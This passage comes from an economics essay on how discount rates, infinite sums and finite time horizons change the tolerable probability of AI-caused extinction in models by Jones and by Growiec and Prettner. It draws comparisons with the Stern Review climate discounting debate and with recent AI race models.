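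All three figures assume that the gain is permanent. If births stay constant and life expectancy would have doubled a century later without the AI, the AI adds only a finite number of years of life, and an undiscounted planner refuses any risk, as with the singularity.

### What happens when the sum is infinite

Growiec and Prettner run into the same boundary from another side in *The Economics of p(doom)*, because they allow γ to fall below 1. Flow utility then has no ceiling, and in the long run it grows at about (1 − γ)g a year. The planner's discount rate has to exceed that growth rate for the total to be finite. Without AI the condition is

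ρ > (1 − γ)g,

and with an AI that serves human interests it is ρ > (1 − γ)g_AI, where ρ already allows for any population growth. When γ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and any positive discount rate is enough.

The condition is hard to meet when AI makes growth very fast. With γ at 0.7, the discount rate must exceed 0.5% a year without AI, 3% if AI raises growth to 10%, and 9% if it raises growth to 30% (own calculation). Governments and economists rarely use rates as high as 9%.

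In one of the paper's scenarios, AI either kills everyone immediately or serves human interests and raises growth for good. The tolerable probability of immediate extinction, when growth rises to 30% a year, is:

| Curvature γ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Not defined | Any below 100% | Any below 100% | Any below 100% |
| 1 | 87.9% | 69.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |
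| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

In the first row, at discount rates of 1% to 5%, the future without AI has a finite value and the future with AI has an infinite one. An infinite value multiplied by any nonzero chance of survival is still infinite, so the planner builds the AI unless extinction is certain. At 0.2%, both futures have infinite value, and Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison as not defined.

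The third possible result occurs when AI is certain to cause extinction, but at a later date. At γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2%, the future without AI has infinite value and the future with AI ends, so the planner refuses the AI however distant the extinction. When the sums are finite, the date matters. At γ = 1.5, ρ = 3% and growth of 30%, the planner accepts the AI if extinction comes at least 196 years after it takes over.

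Jones's second model has the same regions when AI halves mortality. If ρ − b is above −0.5%, the futures with and without AI both have finite value, and the cutoff for acceptable risk is an ordinary percentage. Between −1% and −0.5%, only the future with AI has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk below 100%. At −1% or lower, both have infinite value and the formula gives no cutoff.

A planner can still compare some infinite futures by their running totals of utility. In the "not defined" case, utility with AI grows so much faster that its running total, multiplied by any fixed chance of survival, eventually overtakes the running total without AI and stays ahead (own calculation). A planner who ranked futures this way would accept any risk below 100% in this case too. The calculation at 0.2% therefore fails only because the infinite sum does not produce a number. Reaching a ranking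 by running totals does not make it more persuasive, since it still depends on utility that rises without limit.

Growiec and Prettner write that more patient planners tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction because they put more weight on the benefits of fast growth. Their figures support this for γ = 1, where the tolerable risk rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. But the tolerable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% for γ = 1.5, and by a factor of about six for γ = 2. This is the same reversal as in the two versions of the zero-discount limit above. The paper's text gives the tolerable risk at γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3% as 0.0028%, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

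The corrected figure is still far below what Jones's approach would produce, because of how Growiec and Prettner scale utility rather than because of the infinite horizon. They measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, where flow utility is zero, and do not calibrate utility to the value of a statistical life. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. People are then already within half a percent of maximum utility, so AI can add almost nothing. Setting the value of a year of life to six years of consumption, while keeping the same growth rates, 3% discount rate and infinite horizon, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 15.9% (own calculation).

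## Stopping the count after a century or a millennium

A modeller who stops counting at a finite year has no convergence problem, because finitely many years always add up to a finite total, even if the discount rate is zero or negative. But the modeller then has to defend the choice of year. That choice can change the risk cutoff ninefold or barely move it, depending mostly on the discount rate. The calculations in this section count nothing after the horizon, so their terminal value is zero.

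### The share of the future that a horizon captures

For the toy civilisation, which yields one unit of welfare every year, the count up to year H is worth (1 − e^(−rH))/r and the endless count 1/r. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the whole that the horizon captures:

1 − e^(−rH).

| Effective discount rate r | Share captured in 100 years | Share captured in 1,000 years | Years needed to capture 95% |
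|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 100 |
| 2% | 86% | Over 99.9% | 150 |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 3,000 |

The share captured depends only on the product of the discount rate r and the horizon H, so if r is ten times lower, H must be ten times longer to capture the same share (own calculation).

Climate economists have argued for two decades over where to stop the count. The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, used a very low discount rate and recommended deep cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus pointed out in The New York Review of Books that, in the review's estimates, relatively little damage occurs over the coming century and most occurs after 2200. Stopping the count after 100 years would therefore have removed most of the review's case for action.

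Nordhaus thought the low rate gave the distant future too much influence. He imagined, in a passage that Mankiw (2006) reproduced on his blog, that scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. On the review's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. That is roughly 1,500 years' worth of the damage (own calculation). At an effective rate of 2%, with γ at 1 so that growth does not affect the comparison, it would be worth paying only about 0.01% of a year's consumption. A planner who stopped counting in 2200 would pay nothing at any discount rate.

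### Jones's second model with an end date

The formula for total welfare in the second model contains two perpetuities of the form 1/x. To stop the count at year H, the modeller replaces each 1/x with

A(x) = (1 − e^(−xH))/x.

With today's population and consumption set to 1, total welfare up to the horizon is

U_H = ū × A(r) − [1/(γ − 1)] × A(r + (γ − 1)g).

An immediate singularity removes the second term. If the AI leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff at γ = 2 and v = 6 is therefore A(r + g0)/(7 × A(r)), where g0 is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The results are as follows (own calculation):

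| Effective discount rate r | Count stops after 100 years | Count stops after 1,000 years | Count never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0% |

In the 100-year column, cutting the discount rate from 2% to zero, which covers most of the range that economists and philosophers argue about, lowers the cutoff by only two percentage points. In the top row, extending the count from a century to all of time lowers the cutoff by only one point. The cutoff drops below 2% only when the discount rate is low and the count is long. At r = 0.1%, the planner tolerates about nine times as much risk with a century-long count as with an endless one.

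These differences can change the decision. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers gives two median estimates of the risk, 5% and 10%. At a 5% risk and a 1% discount rate, a planner who counts a century uses the AI, but one who counts a millennium refuses it. At a 10% risk, the planner refuses it in every case in the table.

The horizon matters so much at low rates because the gain from the AI arrives early, while the loss from extinction is spread over all future years. The table below shows the gain and the loss separately at r = 0.1%, in units of flow utility (own calculation).

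| Count stops after | Gain from the singularity | Value of the future without AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 41.8 | 624 | 6.3% |
| 200 years | 46.9 | 1,222 | 3.7% |
| 500 years | 47.6 | 2,707 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 years | 47.6 | 4,377 | 1.1% |
| No end | 47.6 | 6,952 | 0.7% |

The first century contains 88% of the gain from AI but only 9% of the value that extinction would destroy. The gain comes early because people without AI approach the ceiling on their own and have little left to gain after the first century. After about two centuries the gain stops growing, while the loss from extinction grows with every further year the planner counts.

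A very short horizon does not make the planner reckless in this model. As H shrinks towards zero, the cutoff rises only to 14.3%, or one seventh, which is the gap between today's flow utility and the ceiling. Extinction is immediate, so even a planner who counts only a single decade would lose the whole decade.

The pattern also holds when the other assumptions change (own calculation). If the AI raises growth to 10% instead of causing a singularity, the cutoffs at r = 0.1% are 4.9% for a century and 0.54% for an endless count. With a singularity and γ at 3, they are 1.9% and 0.19%. With γ at 1.01, the horizon matters much less. The cutoff falls only from 93% to 79% because the ceiling is so far away that the AI's advantage lasts for millennia.

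### A horizon as a hidden discount rate

Some modellers reject pure time preference because they think a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives. If they then stop the count at a finite date, they reintroduce much of the time preference they rejected. In the singularity case with γ = 2, a planner who counts only 100 years without discounting has the same 6.2% cutoff as one who counts forever and discounts at 1.5% a year (own calculation). That rate is above the 0% to 1% range that British government guidance treats as plausible for pure time preference. A horizon of 1,000 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.105%, and one of 10,000 years to about 0.01%, so for a long horizon of H years the equivalent rate is close to 1/H.

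An undiscounted century and a 1.5% discount rate match only for this decision. Discounting at 1.5% reduces the weight of later years gradually, so year 50 counts 47% as much as today and year 150 counts 11% as much. An undiscounted century gives years 1 to 100 full weight and year 101 none. If the planner keeps moving the horizon to stay 100 years ahead, year 101 goes from no weight to full weight within a year, although nothing about it has changed. Constant discounting avoids this because the relative weights of any two future years stay the same as time passes.

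At an effective rate of 2% or more, the choice between a century, a millennium and forever changes Jones's cutoff by about a percentage point. Raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 2.6%, so at these rates γ deserves more of a modeller's attention than the horizon. At effective rates below about 0.5%, the horizon becomes one of the most important numbers in the model, and a cutoff reported without it leaves out much of what determined the result.

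### When a longer count makes the planner bolder

So far, stopping the count early has always made the planner accept more risk. The effect reverses if the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The next table shows this case, keeping the singularity and γ = 2 (own calculation, except for Jones's endless-horizon cutoffs at 1% and −0.45%).

| ρ − b | Count stops after 100 years | Count stops after 1,000 years | Count never stops |
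|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| 0% | 25% | 52% | 52% |
| −0.45% | 26% | 78% | 91% |
| −0.5% | 27% | 81% | Any risk below 100% |
| −1% | 28% | 97% | No figure |

At ρ − b = −0.45%, which Jones uses for his longtermist planner, the 91% cutoff falls to 78% if the count stops after a millennium and to 26% if it stops after a century. It falls because the benefits of lower mortality build up slowly in this model, through faster population growth. After a century the population is 65% larger than it would have been, and most of the extra people live much later.

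In the last two rows, the endless sum no longer gives an ordinary percentage. Stopping the count produces one, but the figure depends almost entirely on the horizon. At −1%, the planner tolerates a risk of 28% with a century and 97% with a millennium. Truncation removes the mathematical failure, but there is still no reason to prefer one answer to the other. One practical merit of the 100-year column is that its cutoffs stay between 23% and 28% whatever the modeller assumes about births and patience.

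Faster growth can also cause such a reversal. Suppose γ is 1, mortality does not change, and the AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. Utility then has no ceiling, and the AI's advantage widens every year. At r = 0.1%, the cutoff is 36% if the count stops after a century, 70% if it stops after a millennium and 75% if it never stops (own calculation).

A single formula covers both directions. Let s0 be the share of the no-AI future's total value that falls before the horizon, and s_AI the same share for the future with AI. The cutoff with a horizon is

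δ*_H = 1 − (s0/s_AI) × (1 − δ*),

where δ* is the cutoff for an endless count (own derivation). Truncation therefore favours whichever option pays early. If a larger share of value arrives before the horizon with AI than without it, stopping early raises the cutoff, and if a smaller share does, stopping early lowers it.

In the singularity case at r = 0.1% without a mortality gain, the first century accounts for 9.5% of the value with AI and 9.0% of the value without it. This difference is small, but it raises the cutoff from 0.7% over an endless horizon to 6.3%. With halved mortality at ρ − b = −0.45%, the first century accounts for 4.9% of the value with AI and 41% of the value without it, so stopping there lowers the cutoff from 91% to 26%. If the two shares are equal, as in Jones's simple model, the horizon doesn't affect the cutoff.

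So whether a short horizon is cautious or reckless depends on when the benefits arrive. If utility has a ceiling, a short horizon makes the planner more willing to gamble on an AI that mainly makes people richer. It makes the planner less willing to gamble on an AI that mainly lengthens lives and so enlarges the population.

### Certain extinction at a known date

A finite sum can also represent actual extinction. If humanity is certain to die out in year T, there is no welfare after T, so the value of the future is the sum up to that year. The horizon then applies only to the branch with AI, and the sum for the branch without AI continues forever.

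*The Economics of p(doom)*, which Growiec's list of publications places in the journal *Economic Modelling* in 2026, uses this set-up to ask how late extinction would have to come for a planner to accept it. Without AI, consumption grows at 1.75% a year and humanity never dies out. With AI, consumption grows much faster until year T, when everyone dies. Flow utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

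where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. After extinction, utility is zero. The break-even date is the T at which the finite sum with AI equals the endless sum without it. With AI growth at 30% a year, the break-even dates, in years after an AI takeover, are:

| Curvature γ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 267 | 85 | 42 | 30 |
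| 1.5 | 3,567 | 613 | 196 | 118 |
| 2 | 6,551 | 1,186 | 379 | 225 |

Growiec and Prettner highlight a break-even date of 196 years, for γ = 1.5 and a discount rate ρ of 3%. The date is later for more patient planners, who put more weight on the years after it. The speed of AI growth matters surprisingly little when utility has a ceiling. At the same γ and ρ, raising growth from 5% to 40% a year moves the break-even date only from 228 years to 194.

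The 196-year figure is equivalent to the paper's tolerable risk of immediate extinction, which is 0.28% for the same parameters. When γ is above 1 and growth is fast, people are very close to the utility ceiling long before T. Extinction at T then destroys a future as valuable as the one immediate extinction would destroy, but the planner discounts the loss by e^(−ρT). Certain extinction after T years is therefore about as bad as immediate extinction with probability e^(−ρT), which is 0.28% for ρ = 3% a year and T = 196 (own calculation). The equivalence fails when γ is 1 or below, because flow utility then keeps rising and the years after T are worth more than today's.

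The same reasoning applies to a small chance of a delayed catastrophe. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI starts out with the right goals but cannot correct them when circumstances change, and so kills everyone 50 years after taking over. With γ = 1.5, ρ = 3% and growth of 30%, the planner tolerates a 1.2% probability of this, compared with 0.28% for immediate extinction. The ratio is close to e^(0.03 × 50), or 4.5. At ρ = 0.2%, the delay raises the tolerable probability by only about a tenth.

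The dates also depend on how the paper scales utility. At γ = 1.5, its scaling puts people already so close to the utility ceiling that an AI has to leave them alive for a very long time to compensate for an eventual catastrophe. The next table gives recalculated break-even dates, in years, for γ = 1.5, with a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration, and a horizon applied to both branches (own calculation).

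| Discount rate ρ | Count stops after 100 years | Count stops after 1,000 years | Count never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54 | 63 | 63 |
| 1% | 77 | 214 | 214 |
| 0.2% | 84 | 861 | 1,571 |
| 0% | 85 | 973 | None |

When the planner counts all future years and discounts them at 3%, the change of scale lowers the earliest acceptable extinction date from 196 years away to 63. Patience still matters, since at 0.2% the planner requires more than 1,500 years. If the same patient planner stops counting after a century, an AI that is certain to end humanity in 84 years becomes acceptable. At a zero rate, a planner who counts a millennium gives up its last 27 years in exchange for faster growth. A planner who counts forever at that rate refuses the AI whatever the extinction date, because only the future without it has infinite value.

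A short horizon therefore works badly when extinction is delayed. In the singularity model, extinction was immediate, so a planner who counted only a century still lost the whole century. Here, that planner counts no loss from extinction in year 100 or later, even though the loss can be very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates that a planner with γ = 1, a 3% discount rate and AI growth of 30% would give up 92% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid certain extinction 100 years after the takeover. At a 5% discount rate, the figure is 27%. A planner with the same preferences and a 100-year horizon would give up nothing.

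The 92% figure itself depends on strong assumptions. Growth of 30% a year for a century multiplies consumption about ten-trillion-fold, and with γ at 1 each further doubling benefits people as much as the first (own calculation). Few economists would defend either assumption over such a period. In this example the years after the first century account for about 12% of total welfare, compared with 5% for a constant stream discounted at the same 3% rate (own calculation). The capture formula understates the share of welfare beyond the horizon whenever yearly welfare keeps growing. The planner would give up 92% of consumption to keep the years after the first century because, with γ at 1, even that cut takes only about 2.5 units off yearly flow utility, which starts near 11 and passes 40 by the end of the century.

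A known end date also makes the discount rate change as the date approaches, as Growiec and Prettner show in their separate paper on extinction risk and impatience. Standard models keep the rate constant by assuming "perpetual youth", meaning that a person's remaining life expectancy is the same at every age. If everyone knows that humanity ends in year T, someone alive ten years before then has at most ten years left, so that assumption fails. A constant yearly chance of extinction, with no known date, restores a constant rate in the long run.

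### Risk estimates have horizons too

A planner compares the cutoff with an estimate of the risk, which usually covers only the period up to a set date. Growiec and Prettner note that people typically ask how likely human extinction is within this century. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

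Jones's cutoff is calculated as if all the danger came on the first day. If the 3% is instead spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, and people live at the utility ceiling in the meantime, it does as much harm as an immediate risk of 1.6% at r = 2% and 2.9% at r = 0.1% (own calculation). A planner who counts beyond 2100 also has to consider the danger after that. If it continued at the same yearly rate forever, it would be equivalent to an immediate risk of 2.0% at r = 2% and 29% at r = 0.1%. At r = 2%, the years after 2100, which the forecast doesn't cover, add little to the risk that the planner should compare with the cutoff, but at r = 0.1% they account for nine tenths of it.

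## What value to place at the end of a finite horizon

All the truncated cutoffs so far come from a modeller who enters zero at the horizon. Two other entries are common. The modeller can freeze the last year's flow utility and value it forever, or can let growth continue after the horizon as it did before. If the effective discount rate is the same on both branches, all of these entries fit one formula:

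δ* = 1 − [U0(H) + e^(−rH) × W0]/[U_AI(H) + e^(−rH) × W_AI].

U0(H) and U_AI(H) are total welfare up to year H without and with the AI. W0 and W_AI are the corresponding terminal values, measured at year H. If each terminal value equals the true continuation value, the choice of H makes no difference, as with the toy civilisation.

### Zero, a frozen final year, or continued growth

The next table returns to the singularity case, with γ = 2, ordinary growth of 2% a year and a 100-year horizon (own calculation). Terminal values are in units of flow utility.

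| Entry at year 100 | Terminal values without and with AI, r = 2% | Cutoff, r = 2% | Terminal values without and with AI, r = 0.1% | Cutoff, r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 8.1% | 0 and 0 | 6.3% |
| Last year frozen | 343 and 350 | 7.3% | 6,865 and 7,000 | 2.3% |
| Growth continues | 347 and 350 | 7.1% | 6,994 and 7,000 | 0.7% |

A modeller who sets the terminal value to zero in effect assumes that everyone dies at year 100 whatever the planner does, so extinction today destroys only a century of welfare. At r = 2%, the resulting cutoff is only one percentage point too high. At r = 0.1%, the modeller still counts most of the AI's gain but compares it with a future worth 666 units instead of 7,000.

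Freezing has the opposite fault, getting the size of the future almost right but exaggerating what the AI adds. After a century of 2% growth, people without AI are about 7.4 times as rich as today and have a flow utility of 6.86, against a ceiling of 7. Freezing keeps them 0.14 units below the ceiling forever, although continued growth would shrink the gap by 2% a year. This permanent shortfall raises the AI's apparent gain from 47.6 units to 164 at r = 0.1%, but adds less than half a unit to a gain of 25 at r = 2%.

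At r = 0.1%, the two positive entries for the no-AI future differ by less than 2%, but one cutoff is more than three times the other. The AI's gain is so small compared with the future it puts at risk that a small percentage error in the terminal value can exceed the gain.

Entering zero is safe once r × H is large, because little weight then remains after the horizon. Freezing can become safe much earlier, once ordinary growth has brought people close to the ceiling. With a 1,000-year count at r = 0.1%, freezing gives the correct 0.7%, while entering zero still gives 1.1%.

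Freezing at year 100 is also the right entry for someone who expects ordinary growth to end around then. If growth lasts for two centuries and then stops for good, the cutoff at r = 0.1% is 0.9%.

### The same payoff on both branches

A fourth possibility is to enter the same positive number with and without the AI. This implies that life after the horizon is worth a great deal, but that the planner's choice no longer affects its value. The next table compares this option with the other entries at r = 0.1% and H = 100, using the value of the no-AI future as the common number (own calculation). In the last column, utility has no ceiling and the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year.

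| Entry at year 100 | Singularity, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.3% | 36% |
| Last year frozen | 2.3% | 49% |
| Same payoff on both branches | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Growth continues | 0.7% | 75% |

If utility is bounded, assigning the same terminal value to survival with and without AI gives nearly the same result as an infinite horizon, because people without AI would have gained nearly all of its benefits anyway. If utility is unbounded, the AI's advantage keeps growing, and a common terminal value removes nearly all of that advantage while still counting the full loss from extinction. Freezing each path at the level it reaches at the horizon also understates the AI's value when utility is unbounded, because it leaves out the faster growth that makes the AI attractive.

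### How climate economists close their models

Climate economists have had to settle this question in practice, because their models run for centuries. The Stern Review used a model called PAGE2002, which projects emissions, warming and damage up to 2200, but the Review's welfare sum runs to infinity. *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007), which Nicholas Stern co-wrote in reply to critics, explains that the Review in effect assumed that emissions fall in 2200 to the rate the Earth can absorb, so that damage levels off. Because consumption keeps growing, this amounts to holding the percentage loss constant. The reply presents this assumption as cautious, since the estimated cost of climate change would be higher if emissions kept growing after 2200. It describes the estimate as highly sensitive to this but doesn't give a number.

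That closing assumption matters a great deal. The Review set pure time preference at 0.1% a year and γ at 1. With γ at 1, a given percentage loss of consumption reduces utility by the same amount however rich people are. So if the percentage loss is constant and population is stable, 82% of its total weight falls after 2200, the period PAGE2002 does not model. With pure time preference at 1.5%, the share is 5% (own calculation).

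Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, showed the effect in the Review's figures. In the scenario with fast warming, catastrophic risk and non-market damage, mean losses are under 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The Review summarizes this scenario as a loss of 14.4% of consumption, now and forever. Damage over the next two centuries averages only about 5%, and Nordhaus attributed the difference to near-zero discounting, which lets the long run outweigh everything earlier.

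A rough reconstruction from those three dates separates the discount rate from the closing assumption. It draws straight lines between the dates, holds population constant and expresses each result as an equivalent constant loss over the years counted (own calculation):

| Pure time preference | Count stops in 2200 | Loss of 13.8% continues forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 12% |
| 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

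The published 14.4% is higher than 12%, but it also averages over many possible outcomes and allows for a growing population. The closing assumption more than doubles the loss at the Review's discount rate, but adds less than a percentage point at a rate of 1.5%.

*A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2007) concluded that the Stern Review's case depends decisively on a near-zero time discount rate combined with a specific utility function. Dietz and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that with the Stern Review's values the infinite sum only just converges, which puts strong weight on future damage, and that some readers might not accept this. Raising pure time preference from 0.1% to 1.5% lowers their central estimate of an 11% loss by 7.8 percentage points. Using the steepest rise in damage with temperature in their range adds 23.3 points, so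 the estimate is sensitive to more than discounting.

They defended the low rate on ethical grounds. The 0.1% is the annual chance that the world ends, about one in ten per century, and they argued that any higher rate discriminates by date of birth. At 2% a year, someone born in 2008 would count half as much as someone born in 1973. This is a reason not to give less weight to people born after 2200, but it isn't evidence of how much damage they will suffer, which the closing assumption has to specify.

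Costs and benefits also need the same horizon. Tol and Yohe (2006) accused the Review of counting the cost of climate policy over too short a period, while its low discount rate put enormous weight on damage after 2050. Dietz and colleagues replied that they had assumed a cost of 1% of GDP forever, although it would probably fall. The complaint would be serious if it were correct, because at 0.1% the years up to 2050 carry only about 4% of the weight of a permanent cost (own calculation). A modeller who counted costs to 2050 and damage forever would therefore make almost any policy look cheap.

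More recent climate models usually set a distant end date and a terminal value of zero. The 2023 version of DICE, Nordhaus's model, runs for about four centuries from 2020. It gives no value to welfare after the final period, but it fixes the savings rate in the later periods because the planner in the model would otherwise stop investing and consume the capital stock as the end approached. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases, meaning the damage in dollars from one more tonne of emissions, stop at 2300. At the agency's central near-term discount rate of 2%, less than 1% of the present value of a constant yearly loss would fall after 2300 (own calculation), but the share would be larger for losses that grow with the economy.

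Setting the terminal value to zero is safer in a climate model than in a model of extinction, for a reason unrelated to the discount rate. If people will be alive after the horizon with or without the climate policy, and the policy no longer affects them by then, their welfare W appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so zero gives the same answer as the true value. In a gamble with a probability δ of extinction, the planner compares (1 − δ) × [U_AI(H) + e^(−rH) × W] with U0(H) + e^(−rH) × W. The W terms differ by δ × e^(−rH) × W, which is the expected loss from extinction after the horizon. An AI model that borrows a terminal value of zero from climate economics therefore omits a term that climate models could usually leave out without changing the answer.

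### Official guidance

Government manuals rarely set a single end date for all analyses. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, asks agencies to look far enough ahead to include all the significant benefits and costs a rule is likely to have. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but an executive order that President Trump signed on 31 January 2025 told the budget office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 version.

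In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book suggests appraising many projects over 10 years, and buildings and infrastructure over up to 60, with a residual value for assets that outlast the period. It lowers the discount rate in steps for effects more than 30 years away, so the Treasury clearly expects some appraisals to cover more than 60 years.

The American test works well at the discount rates that the 2003 circular recommends for ordinary rules, 3% and 7% a year. A constant stream has 95% of its value in the first century at 3%, and in the first 43 years at 7% (own calculation). Extinction is a harder case, because the loss is as large in any later year as in the first. At an effective rate of 0.1%, "all the significant costs" would extend over about 3,000 years. An agency that followed the wording could not justify stopping at a century at that rate, although stopping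 there would make little difference at the usual rates.

### Why the modeller stopped

A modeller may end the horizon because nobody knows what happens later, because the software needs a last period, or because they believe the welfare of later people should not count. These reasons call for different terminal values, so if a paper gives the end date but not the reason for it, readers cannot tell whether its terminal value is appropriate.

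If the horizon is finite to limit computation, the terminal value should be the best available estimate of the continuation value. The modeller can check this value by changing the horizon and seeing whether the cutoff changes. In the singularity case at r = 0.1%, a terminal value of zero gives a cutoff of 6.3% with a 100-year horizon, 1.1% with 1,000 years and 0.7% with 5,000 years, by which point it has converged (own calculation). Using the continuation value gives 0.7% at all three horizons with no extra computation.

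Modelers most often end the horizon because they know too little about what comes after it, and this is the reason for which a terminal value of zero is least appropriate. Nordhaus objected that the Stern Review had extended damage estimates from his earlier work with Joseph Boyer far beyond 2100, although he and Boyer had warned that such projections were particularly unreliable. That is a good reason to doubt any particular figure for damage in 2300, but it doesn't justify treating human life in 2300 as worthless, as a terminal value of zero would.

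The right terminal value depends on what the modeller is uncertain about. A modeller who doesn't know whether the AI will still be improving lives after year 100 has grounds for entering the same payoff on both branches, which gives a cutoff of 0.6% in the singularity case. A modeller who doesn't know whether there will be anything of value after year 100 should enter an average over the possibilities. If the later years are worth 7,000 units with a probability of one half and nothing otherwise, whether or not the planner uses the AI, the cutoff is 1.1%. With a probability of one in ten, it is 3.2%, about half the 6.3% that results from entering zero (own calculation). Uncertainty about the later years therefore raises the cutoff above 0.6%, but the cutoff gets close to 6.3% only if the modeller is nearly certain that those years hold nothing of value.

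A terminal value of zero is correct if, on ethical grounds, later people's welfare does not count, and the modeller must then apply it to gains as well as losses. But it is hard to find an ethical view that singles out a calendar year as the cutoff. A planner who cares only about people now alive, for instance, has no reason to stop counting in 2126. The welfare this planner counts declines gradually as those people die, and a modeller can value what remains with the same evidence on the value of a statistical life used to set today's flow utility.

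### Fixed payoffs in recent AI models

Several recent papers on AI risk model a short dangerous period and then assume what happens afterward. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), the dangerous period is a takeoff, during which AI systems go from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. During this period, a laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator who wants more safety research has to decide whether to take the computing power from customers or from capability research.

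The danger ends with the takeoff, and the regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe, so the paper's model doesn't need a value for humanity's survival. It does need a value for the services that customers receive after the takeoff, because slowing capability research delays them. Gan considers two continuations. In one, all the computing power that capability research no longer needs goes to customers at once, raising their share from 45% to 95%. Delay is then expensive, and customers are the cheaper source of computing power. In the other, customers stay at 45%, delay costs little, and capability research is the cheaper source. In the baseline, customers become the cheaper source when their share after the takeoff rises above 63.5%.

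The evidence is mixed on which continuation is realistic. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it may end up with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. The answer also depends on how much the regulator will ask customers to sacrifice. At a service budget three times the baseline, capability research is the cheaper source under either continuation.

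Gan applies the same continuation to full-speed development and to every alternative. Gan warns that if the model assumed a finished frontier served customers less than a slowed one, safety research would get credit for gains that come from that assumption about what follows. An extinction model has the same problem when the modeller freezes one branch at a lower level than the other, as in the 2.3% cutoff above.

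Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, represents the whole future after a catastrophe with a single number, D. Two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes a prize, the loser gets approximately nothing, and both lose D if there is a catastrophe, whichever of them deployed. D therefore drops out of the comparison that determines when they move, so they would race just as fast whether it represented a century of lost welfare or a million years of it.

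In Jones's simple model, the length of the future drops out of the decision because a longer future enlarges the gain and the loss in the same proportion. In Tan's race it enlarges only the loss, but the rivals disregard that loss because neither can avoid it by waiting. The size of D still matters in judging the race. A social planner would wait longer, and a larger D widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which both rivals deploy even though the expected result is negative. Tan sets the social cost of ruin in the two-player game at 2D, so people not yet born count only if the rivals include them in their own D.

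The cancellation depends on the assumption that holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely. In a simplified version (own calculation), let V be the prize and D the loss from a catastrophe, and suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% whoever deploys. Deploying first is worth 0.9V − 0.1D and coming second is worth −0.1D, so a player prefers to go first for any D. If holding back reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, coming second is worth −0.08D, and a player will hold back when D is more than 45 times V. A government that counts only the next few decades might put D below 45V, while one that counts many centuries might put it far above.

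The timing of the decision also matters. Tan contrasts the result with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice two rivals face before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that once the race is under way, each side takes the other's acceleration as given, and a larger D no longer deters either of them. On that account, the value governments place on the years after a catastrophe can restrain them only if they act on it before the race starts.

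## Counting only the lives of people now alive

When a planner counts only the people alive today, their death rate m sets the horizon. Leaving out the unborn sets the birth rate b to zero in the effective discount rate, which becomes r = ρ + m. If the average person has 40 years left and faces the same risk of death every year, m is 1/40, or 2.5%, and a planner with no pure time preference (ρ = 0) still discounts the future at 2.5% a year. In that case, 37% of today's people would still be alive after 40 years and 8% after a century (own calculation).

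This horizon lengthens if AI lowers the death rate, so the planner then counts more years with the AI than without it.

### One person's remaining life as the continuation value

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much of their income people should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts from the example of Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

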